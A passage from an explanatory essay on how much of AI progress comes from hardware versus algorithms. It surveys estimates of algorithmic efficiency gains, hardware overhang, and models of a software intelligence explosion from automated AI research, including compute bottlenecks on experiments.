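The total gain is 900 points. If the computer changes first, 200 points are credited to hardware and 700 to software, but if the program changes first, the split is 400 and 500. The splits differ because 200 of the points appear only when a player has both the new computer and the new program. In this example, the new program makes better use of a fast machine.

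### Threefold a year for language models

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, analyzed 231 models from 2012 to 2023. Few of these models had reached the same level of performance, so the group modified a scaling law like DeepMind's so that each parameter and each token of text could count for more each year. The fitted formula implied that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved every 8.4 months, with a confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is nearly a threefold improvement a year, about the rate that Alexander used to correct Cotra's forecast.

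The formula treats all developers in a given year as equally skilled, though their skill varies. Ho later acknowledged this in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), and reported an argument by the researcher Parker Whitfill that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower. Compute and methods also improved together, so their effects are hard to separate in historical data.

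### Putting many tests on one scale

Another difficulty is that models soon get nearly full marks on any one test, so no single test can track progress for long. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 tests. They gave each model a number for capability and each test a number for difficulty, choosing the values that best predicted the scores. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. Researchers can then compare models that never took the same test.

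They related capability to training compute with the formula:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. The central estimate of k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. To match one year's rise in b by adding only compute, a developer would have to use e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much compute. The compute needed for a fixed capability was therefore falling about sixfold a year.

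Everything depends on k, which the group estimated from only 12 models, four from each of three generations of Meta's Llama:

| Models used to estimate k | k | Yearly fall in compute needed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

A lower k gives a higher rate, because if compute helps less, algorithms must explain more of the improvement. The full range runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. Ho and colleagues also looked at the models that used their compute most efficiently, whether or not they were the most capable, and found a central estimate of ninefold a year.

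### Catching up

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a higher figure. It measures how fast the compute other developers need to reach a capability falls once one developer has reached it. Its method is closer to the AlexNet one, because it tracks the model that used the least compute at each of several levels on Artificial Analysis's index of AI capabilities. For models released from 2023 to 2025, compute fell 16-fold a year at the median level and about 60-fold a year in a weighted average.

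One of the examples compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B took about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train, roughly a tenth of what Alibaba had used for Qwen2.5-72B about seven and a half months earlier, yet it performed better. A tenfold saving in that time is equivalent to about 40-fold in a year. But the newer model reasons at length before answering, and generating the extra text takes more computation, which offsets some of the saving in training.

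Developers who are catching up have advantages that leaders lack. They know that the goal is achievable, and they can train a small model on the output of a larger one (distillation). A government can therefore use the rate of catching up to estimate how soon a dangerous capability might spread, but not how fast the best models would improve if their compute stayed the same.

The estimate is also sensitive to individual models. At one level, the estimated rate was about 30,000-fold a year. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to reach that level, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with an estimated tenth of the compute, but algorithms are very unlikely to have improved tenfold in that week.

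Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, argued that such a wide spread made the method unreliable. He also suspected that Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1, which had used a lot of compute for their ability, were responsible for the result. In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, its author repeated the calculation without those two models. The average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, and Shah withdrew that objection. He agreed that threefold a year was too low an estimate of catch-up progress.

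In September 2025 the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored about 65 on the index after training on an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The post's author expected a model to reach 65 with a twentieth of that compute by 29 September 2026. Shah's forecast was similar, at about a thirteenth. Artificial Analysis has since changed its index, so current scores can't show which forecast was better.

### What the test rewards

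Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared models released between late 2022 and early 2025. Methods shared across the industry had reduced the compute needed 7.5-fold on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions. The reduction was 11-fold on difficult mathematics problems, perhaps because developers had concentrated on mathematics.

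Newer tests also favour newer models, which exaggerates algorithmic progress. Artificial Analysis's index, for example, includes tasks that require a model to use software tools, and hardly anyone trained models to do that in 2023. Some developers also train specifically for popular tests, which exaggerates progress further because it raises scores more than usefulness.

Ho's best guess in early 2026 was that the compute needed falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. He thought this rate was hard to reconcile with how little the networks had changed. OpenAI's GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at tenfold a year the later model should be about a million times as efficient. Both are transformers, and DeepSeek-V3's many refinements do not look like enough to account for a gain that large.

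### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran experiments to find the missing improvement. They took a small modern transformer, replaced its newer parts with older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer parts reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. They also compared the transformer with an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. All the tested changes together reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 7.9, compared with the 21.7 expected from multiplying their separate effects.

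The group could not easily test some other improvements, so it used published estimates: about twofold for networks that use only some of their parameters on each token, 1.6-fold for better ways of dividing text into tokens, and at most threefold for better data. Including these brings the total gain to about 76-fold. The growth rate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* implies a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

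The group then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. To reach a fairly high loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, but for a lower loss it needed 29 times as much. The transformer's advantage grew with scale because its error fell faster as compute increased. If each network's avoidable error falls as a power of compute, the saving from switching networks is:

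saving = constant × C^g

The exponent g depends on the difference between the two networks' slopes. With g = 0.3, for example, a thousandfold increase in compute would make the saving about eight times as large. If the slopes are equal, g is zero and the saving is the same at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues found almost no difference in slope between early and modern transformers.

They extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they took as typical for a notable model in 2023:

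| Change | Estimated saving at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers sized according to Kaplan's advice | 352-fold |
| From Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla's balance of network and text | 3.7-fold |
| Other changes, with similar savings at every scale | 2.6-fold |
| Total | About 3,360-fold |

On a logarithmic scale, the first two rows account for 88% of the improvement. The total is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and better data might explain some of the difference. A developer with a small budget would have seen much less progress. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the group thought the gain might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would provide in ten years.

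These figures rely on a very long extrapolation. The networks had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP. The 2023 estimate is therefore for more than 100,000 times as much compute, and a small error in a slope becomes a large error over that distance. Researchers have also put much less effort into making LSTMs work well at large scale. When the group varied the difference between the slopes by 25% in either direction, scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the improvement, although the exact multiples are uncertain.

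Earlier evidence is mixed. *Algorithmic progress in language models* also considered whether slopes were changing, but left this out of its main formula because the effect looked negligible in its data. Those data came from models that many groups had trained in different ways, so a controlled experiment is better suited to finding such an effect. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts the transformer's benefit at 10- to 50-fold at large scale, and reports that some compute-dependent advances help little, or even do harm, at small compute budgets.

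Scale can't be the whole explanation. Ho noted that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a small model by current standards, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Because the figure is for time, it may include faster code as well as savings in computation, but it shows that people can still find large improvements at modest scale.

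### Better data

Some of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from better data. Beren Millidge (2025) argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most of it does. Developers used to train on raw web text, but now they filter it heavily and add text that other models have written for training. Millidge thought changes to the networks and training methods had only recently begun to matter more, partly because reinforcement learning had started to work.

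In September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han tested part of this claim in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They paired published model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years and trained each combination from scratch. On a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest text reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and the newest design reduced it 3.7-fold. Together they reduced it about 15-fold, far less than the 44-fold expected if the two gains multiplied.

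Patel and Han mostly tested their networks with fairly easy multiple-choice questions in English. Networks trained on the Pile, which includes computer code, patents and scientific papers, scored lower than those trained on an older collection of ordinary web pages, but they might have done better on a programming test. Patel and Han also thought that using small networks led them to underestimate the value of design. Many changes to the transformer mainly let developers train much larger networks without training becoming unstable or running out of memory. Careful filtering, however, may matter less for a large network.

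Data also makes the contributions of hardware and methods harder to separate. DistilBERT, a small language model, kept 97% of the ability of the larger model it was trained to imitate, with 3% of the training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model. Counting only the small model's training therefore makes some of the earlier spending on hardware look like algorithmic progress.

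### Why the credit cannot be divided cleanly

Savings that grow with scale do not fit the formula for effective compute, E = A × C, because no single value of A describes them. Suppose that a new network halves the compute needed on a small budget but reduces it 16-fold on a budget a thousand times larger. Measured by how much compute the old network would need for the same result, effective compute is:

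| | Small budget | 1,000 times the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Old network | 1 | 1,000 |
| New network | 2 | 16,000 |

A developer who changes both the network and the hardware gains a factor of 16,000. If the network changes first, it accounts for a factor of 2 and hardware for 8,000. If hardware grows first, it accounts for 1,000 and the network for 16. On a logarithmic scale, the network's share is 7% or 29%, depending on the order. The data can't determine which order is right, because a factor of 8 appears only when the developer has both, like the extra 200 points in the chess example.

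Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case, in which capability equals the smaller of A and C, multiplied by C. With C = 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further has no effect until the developer buys more compute. Even brilliant researchers with fixed compute would soon stop making progress, but a formula fitted to the years of growing compute would predict that they could continue. Cunningham and colleagues think Gundlach and colleagues have shown conclusively that E = A × C is wrong. Ho was more cautious because of the long extrapolation.

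The measured rate of progress also depends on which old method researchers compare with. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger transformers that use only some of their parameters on each token. The series' efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% every year, because its advantage increases with scale, but it is always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so measured progress against them is zero. Nobody invents anything during this period, so a steady yearly rate can come from steady growth in budgets, even if useful ideas are rare.

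### "Mostly hardware" and "mostly ideas"

If E = A × C were correct, dividing the credit would be easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that the training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. On a logarithmic scale, the share that belongs to algorithms would then be:

share = log(yearly gain from algorithms) ÷ log(yearly gain from algorithms × 5)

| Source of the estimate | Yearly gain from algorithms | Algorithms' share |
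|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, compared with LSTMs | 2.1-fold | 32% |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3-fold | 41% |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 53% |
| Ho's best guess in 2026 | 10-fold | 59% |
| MIRI, for catching up | 16- to 60-fold | 63–72% |

The estimates cover different years, and the last row concerns followers rather than leaders. Forethought assumes an even split, near the middle of the table's estimates, in its model of future progress. But the table contains support for either slogan, even before accounting for the uncertainty in each estimate.

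The best recent evidence that hardware contributed most comes from Mertens and colleagues. They used 809 language models to estimate how much of each MMLU-Pro score came from training compute, from methods used across the industry, and from the particular developer. Training compute rose nearly 5,000-fold from Llama 2 70B, the best model of the study's first period, to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best of its last. They attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to scale.

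The formula assumes that a better method multiplies the value of compute equally at every scale, so if a method helps only large models, its extra benefit is counted as a contribution from compute. The results show that no developer reached the frontier without enormous amounts of compute, but they don't show that the methods of 2019 would have done as well with the same amount.

For models behind the frontier, the same data support the view that progress came mostly from ideas. The compute needed for a modest score of 15% fell 50-fold among the main developers, and about 8,000-fold when smaller developers are included. Efficiency also differed greatly between developers, and could differ by a factor of 40 between one company's models. Hardware therefore looks like the main reason a company takes the lead, while better methods look like the main reason others can follow with less compute.

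Hardware's contribution can mean cheaper computation or greater spending on it. If the price of computation halves every two and a half years, a fixed budget buys about 1.3 times as much each year. Most of the fivefold annual growth in training compute must therefore have come from spending more money, and a little from longer or more efficient runs. Algorithmic progress of threefold a year is also much faster than the fall in prices. So if hardware contributed most of the progress in recent years, it was mainly because companies bought far more of it, not because of the falling prices that Moravec and Kurzweil relied on.

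### Compute for finding algorithms

These methods count the compute used to train the final model, but finding better algorithms takes compute too. According to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, final training runs used only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. The rest went to experiments and to training that did not directly produce a released model. Studies of Chinese companies and of OLMo 3, an openly documented family of models, found similar proportions.

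Some of the progress attributed to ideas in these estimates therefore depended on hardware, as Moravec argued. Small experiments are also a poor guide to methods whose advantage grows with scale. Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, has said that many changes that look good at small scale fail at large scale. The opposite can also happen, so a developer without a large machine might discard a method that would have been excellent on one.

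This doesn't prove that progress would stop if hardware stopped improving. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have found methods that suit large compute budgets because their own budgets were growing, which gave them a reason to look. With fixed hardware, they might have put the same effort into methods that work well on small budgets. The historical data can't show what they would have found, because compute kept growing.

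## What better designs could do on existing hardware

Shulman and Sandberg asked how much hardware would already exist on the day somebody finished a human-level program.

### Early or late arrival

The gains from better designs on existing hardware depend on how hard the design problem is. If it is easy, researchers will solve it about as soon as they can afford a fast enough machine. The first human-level system will then use nearly all the computing power its developers can buy, leaving little for extra copies or faster thinking. According to *Why early singularities are softer*, any intelligence explosion would at first be no faster than hardware growth.

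The longer researchers take to solve the design problem, the more hardware will have improved by the time they do. Suppose a project can afford just one machine that is fast enough, and the price of computation halves every two and a half years. If researchers finish the program 25 years later, the same budget will pay for about 1,000 such machines. The developers could then run a thousand copies at once, or perhaps a faster or larger version, and an intelligence explosion could be sudden.

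Optimists about software should therefore expect AI to arrive early and improve gradually, while pessimists should expect it to arrive late and improve abruptly. Sandberg found it hard to argue coherently that AI would arrive late and improve gradually.

He considered the late, abrupt case dangerous because societies would be unprepared and developers would have little time to make the systems safe. Slowing Moore's law would reduce the danger, but he doubted anyone would want to. He also suggested speeding up brain emulation so that it arrives while hardware is still scarce. But if neuroscience turned out to be the obstacle, hardware would pile up in the same way.

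### How many copies the training machines could run

This argument assumes that hardware for running a mind is the scarce resource. Training a large neural network takes far more computation than running it, so a developer who has just enough computation to train one can run many copies of it.

Training a language model takes about three times as much computation per token as using it. In the time it takes to train a model on D tokens, the same chips could therefore process 3 × D tokens with the finished model, whatever its size. An example needs four assumptions:

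- The developer trains the model on 15 trillion tokens, as Meta did with Llama 3.
- Training takes 90 days.
- The chips work as efficiently when they run the model as when they train it.
- Each copy writes 50 tokens per second without stopping, which is much faster than a person can type.

The chips can then process 45 trillion tokens in 90 days, or about 5.8 million per second, which is enough for about 116,000 copies. The third assumption is the weakest, because reading parameters from memory slows a running model. If the chips were only a tenth as efficient, they could still run nearly 12,000 copies.

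*Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from the online companion to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also points out that when training ends, the hardware it used can run large numbers of copies of the AI. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that if AI systems matched expert AI researchers and cost about as much to run as current systems, a single leading developer's computing power could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

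AI developers today train the largest models they can afford, as in Shulman and Sandberg's early case. But their first human-level system would probably not be rare, so an early arrival might be less gradual than Shulman and Sandberg expected.

### Hardware overhang

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines the term as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when the software for the first one is ready. If the software instead comes first, while the hardware is still expensive, powerful systems stay rare for a while.

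Other people use the term differently. Some mean only that enough hardware exists for one human-level system, which means little unless they also specify how efficient the program is. Others mean that developers could quickly make their largest training runs much larger. Still others mean how much more intelligence better algorithms could get from the same compute. Hippke measured something like this by running a modern chess program at the speed of a 1990s computer.

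Whether there is an overhang in AI Impacts' sense depends on how much computation a human-level program needs. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips that each deliver 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in practice. Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ FLOP per second was more likely than not to be enough for such a program. If it is, the developer could run 100,000 copies. If the program needs 10¹⁷, Bostrom's upper figure, the developer could run 1,000.

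The second meaning comes up in debates about pausing AI development. Chips would continue to improve during a pause, so developers might make a sudden leap when it ended. In 2023 Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts asked whether other technologies had shown overhangs of this kind, and his short answer was no. A reader objected that progress in most technologies is limited by research on the technology itself, which stops during a pause, while progress in AI may be limited by compute, which would keep getting cheaper.

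The objection is reasonable, but cheaper chips alone would not produce a very large leap. If the price of computation halves every two and a half years, the same budget would buy four times as much after a five-year pause. That is less than one year's normal growth, since the training compute of the largest models has recently grown about fivefold every year. The leap could be much larger if companies spent the pause buying chips to run their existing models, because they could later use those chips for training.

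Some people concerned about AI risk used to argue for developing AI quickly, so that the most capable systems would always need a large share of the world's hardware and no surplus could build up. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave this as a reason for speed in 2023. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* replies that he then rushed to build far more hardware. It also argues that even an AI system that needs much of the world's computing power might discover new algorithms and chip designs, which could soon lead to a thousand smarter-than-human systems. There may be plenty of room for greater efficiency, since a modern data centre uses as much power as a small city and a person uses about as much as a large light bulb.

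### AI systems that do the design work

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, 2025) considers what would happen if AI systems could do all the work of AI research, from choosing questions to testing new designs. Better software would provide more and better automated researchers, which would improve the software further. If progress kept accelerating this way without new hardware, the result would be a software intelligence explosion.

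The process could also slow down, because researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first. The outcome depends on the returns to research effort, usually called r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Progress speeds up if r is greater than 1, continues at a constant rate if r equals 1, and slows down if r is less than 1.

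A model by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, also of Forethought, gives the time for each doubling of software:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

Here p is lower when researchers working at the same time get in each other's way, or when extra thinking contributes less to research. If p is 1 and the first doubling takes three months, the later ones take:

| r | 1st doubling | 6th doubling | 11th doubling |
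|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 months | 7 months | 17 months |
| 1.0 | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| 1.2 | 3 months | 7 weeks | 4 weeks |

With r at 1.2, the formula produces infinitely many doublings in a little over two years. That can't happen, so Davidson and Houlden made r fall as software approaches an assumed limit.

To estimate r, researchers divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency and effort both triple every year, r is 1. If effort triples but efficiency rises tenfold, as in Ho's best guess, r is about 2.1. If efficiency rises only 2.1-fold, r is about 0.7. Estimates of algorithmic progress therefore differ enough to change the prediction from a slowdown to an explosion.

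Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research. If r stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. But these estimates are based on past work by human researchers who had more hardware every year, and r might not stay the same without that growth.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* criticizes the usual model for counting research effort as one quantity, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper instead separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it does per unit of compute. If only efficiency improves, progress is limited by how quickly people do the remaining tasks. If AI only becomes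 able to do more tasks, the developer has to spread the same number of automated researchers over more work.

The paper estimates separate returns for the range of tasks and for efficiency, and both must be above 1 for an explosion. The central estimates are 3.45 for the range of tasks and only 1.07 for efficiency, and both 95% intervals extend well below 1. An explosion followed in 49% of simulations that drew values at random from the uncertain estimates. The share was zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% in the fifth with the fastest. However, the model leaves out compute for training and experiments, and the main objection to a software intelligence explosion centres on compute for experiments.

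### The need for experiments

AI researchers usually have to test an idea to find out whether it works, and large tests need a lot of compute. If the hardware is fixed, millions of automated researchers might produce good ideas much faster than they could test them.

The production function that Forethought applied to AI research expresses this objection:

Y = [αL^ρ + (1 − α)K^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, L is research labour, K is the compute available for experiments, and α is the weight on labour. If K stays at 1 and ρ is negative, even unlimited labour can raise Y only to (1 − α)^(1/ρ). With equal weights, the gains are:

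| ρ | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Speed with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times | 2 times |
| −0.5 | 3.8 times | 4 times |
| −0.4 | 4.9 times | 5.7 times |
| −0.2 | 10 times | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 18 times | 1,024 times |
| 0 | 32 times | No limit |

Epoch AI objected that limited compute would hold back AI research, using a substitution parameter of −0.4 from a study of American manufacturing to represent how well researchers can replace compute. With that value, even an unlimited number of brilliant researchers would make AI software improve less than six times as fast as it does now, and progress would then slow as new ideas became harder to find. In a Forethought note on compute bottlenecks, Davidson gives the range of economists' estimates as −1.2 to −0.15, all of which imply a limit on how much additional researchers could speed up progress without more compute.

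Davidson doubted that these estimates apply to AI research. They typically come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas automated research could change it by a factor of many thousands. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of cleverer or faster ones. In one survey, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times faster if everyone in the field were as good as the best employee instead of the typical one.

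Over longer periods, economists find values of ρ closer to zero. Davidson, following the economist Charles Jones, suggests this may be because companies eventually find new ways of working that make better use of whatever they have in abundance. Automated researchers could perhaps reorganise their work in days, whereas a factory may take years. Davidson also found it implausible that unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold. This is his weakest argument, because the dispute is about how much such researchers could achieve without more compute.

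His better argument was that the supply of experiments is not really fixed, because if algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on systems of a given ability. A sceptic can answer that the useful experiments are those close in size to the largest models. A company that devotes as much compute to research as to its largest training run can do 100 experiments at 1% of that size. More efficient algorithms would improve the systems being tested without increasing the number of experiments.

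Davidson replied that the world's capacity for such near-frontier experiments had fallen over the previous ten years, because the largest training runs had grown faster than the supply of AI chips. Yet algorithmic progress had not slowed. This is good evidence that researchers don't need a fixed number of large experiments for each advance. But the number of researchers was also growing quickly, and their extra work may have made up for the reduced capacity for experiments.

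Researchers can avoid some large experiments by predicting their results from small ones, as those who worked out scaling laws did. Chan and colleagues call the overall evidence on compute mixed, because researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works at ever larger scales. They also point out that the longest training runs now take three months or more. Automated researchers might avoid this delay by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, but nobody knows how much a model could improve this way.

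Davidson thought the most likely value of ρ was between −0.2 and 0. In that range, limited compute would do little to slow the early stages of an explosion but could stop the later ones. He tentatively estimated a 10–40% chance that effective training compute would grow at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

Davidson and Houlden's later model gives more detailed forecasts. It assumes that automation multiplies research labour by 900, which initially speeds up software progress by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. Their median for r is 1.2, within a range of 0.4 to 3.6. The simulations gave about a 60% chance that three years of AI progress would happen in one year, and about a 20% chance that ten years of progress would. But the model uses ρ = 0, which Davidson had already described as probably a little too high, and Davidson and Houlden have little confidence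 in the exact numbers.

### Two estimates from AI companies

Data from AI companies should be a better guide than data from factories. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between staff and research compute from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how strongly a company shifts from one input to the other when their relative prices change. It is related to ρ by:

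σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ)

If σ is above 1, ρ is positive and extra researchers can make up for a shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative and compute sets a limit.

The first model counted compute in ordinary operations and gave an elasticity of substitution (σ) between compute and researchers of 2.58. At that value, if the price of compute halved relative to wages, companies would use about six times as much of it per employee. This suggests that compute and researchers can easily replace each other.

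The second model, based on the number of near-frontier experiments, gave an estimate for σ of −0.10. In theory σ cannot be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The two models give different results because, relative to wages, the price of an operation fell while the price of a large experiment rose. As operations became cheaper, the companies spent a growing share of their money on computation, as one would expect if it were replacing labour. But the largest AI models grew so quickly that an experiment of comparable size became more expensive. If the companies spent a larger share of their money on something whose price was rising, they presumably could not replace it with labour.

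Whitfill and Wu did not decide between the models. They had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and their staff numbers included people who did no research. They also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption is especially damaging to the second model because it holds constant the number of near-frontier experiments, which is one of the things the model is supposed to explain. It also conflicts with Epoch AI's estimate that final training runs used about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024.

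The forecast depends heavily on the choice of model. If researchers can replace compute, automated research leads to an explosion as long as the returns to research are high enough, which Whitfill and Wu thought possible. If researchers cannot replace compute, an explosion requires each improvement in algorithms to make the next so much easier that even a fixed human staff would produce one, which Whitfill and Wu found implausible.

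### How strong the feedback is in 2026

AI already does a good deal of AI research. Chan and colleagues report that Anthropic's models wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026. The company says that by August the models were completing 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision. OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

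Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether this feedback could sustain an acceleration by itself, without more staff or hardware. They measured capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Their rough calculation runs as follows:

1. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been tripling every year, so r was about 1.
2. Tripling efficiency raised a model's score by about seven points.
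3. To keep progress going without more people or chips, those seven points would have to triple research effort, which means an increase of roughly 15% per point.

They then compared this with AI's actual contribution. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was uncertain and possibly zero. In 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below the threshold. At 15% per point, they would have become more than nine times as productive.

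The true figure is probably lower than 9%, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and engineering is only part of research. But the threshold is uncertain too. If efficiency has been improving tenfold a year rather than threefold, and the other figures stay the same, the threshold falls to about 7%, which is below the survey figure. The calculation therefore can't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration even now, although Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is still too weak.

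They expect it to get stronger. GPT-5 helped researchers more than GPT-2 could, so each point on the index probably adds more than it used to. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used by its own coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

An acceleration could also begin and then stop, because AI may be much better at improving some parts of a system than others. Suppose two processes each use half of the compute in training, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminates that process's compute use, training becomes only twice as efficient. Amdahl's law limits the speed of parallel programs in the same way. AI is likely to make the fastest progress on changes that take little time and compute to test, such as making code run faster, whereas new architectures take much longer to evaluate.

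For the same reason, AI systems might become extremely good at mathematics, programming and improving algorithms without improving as quickly at less well-defined work. They would still be far from general human-level intelligence unless they found a way to learn the rest.

### Design without further hardware

Even pessimists about compute do not claim that software design would stop improving if hardware did. In the production function, a shortage of compute limits how fast software improves but does not cap how good it can eventually become. If efficiency triples in a year at the present speed, it would improve 81-fold in a year at four times that speed, at least until ideas became harder to find.

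Better designs may be able to do much more with existing hardware. Davidson and Houlden suppose that the first system able to automate AI research takes 10²⁸ FLOP to train, and they estimate that training could become about 10,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning. Training would then take 10²⁴ FLOP, the same as the simple estimate for a brain's first 32 years. They guess that the total room for improvement is between 6 and 16 powers of ten, but any improvement beyond the efficiency of human learning is speculative.

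These figures fit McCarthy's view that the main thing lacking was understanding. But they show only that better designs may exist, and finding them could still take a great many experiments. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the advantage of some designs grows with compute, developers with fixed hardware would also lose that source of progress.

Automated research also changes the choice Hanson put to Moravec between paying researchers and buying supercomputers. Once AI can do research, a developer can use the same chips to run either AI researchers or experiments. A software intelligence explosion would need no new hardware, but it would still depend on the enormous amount developers had already bought. In that case, Moravec would be right that plentiful hardware makes design easier, though more directly than he described, because the machines would do much of the designing.

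Companies could test how far researchers and compute can replace each other. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute and comparing their progress. This would be expensive, so they also propose using AI labour in place of human labour. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.
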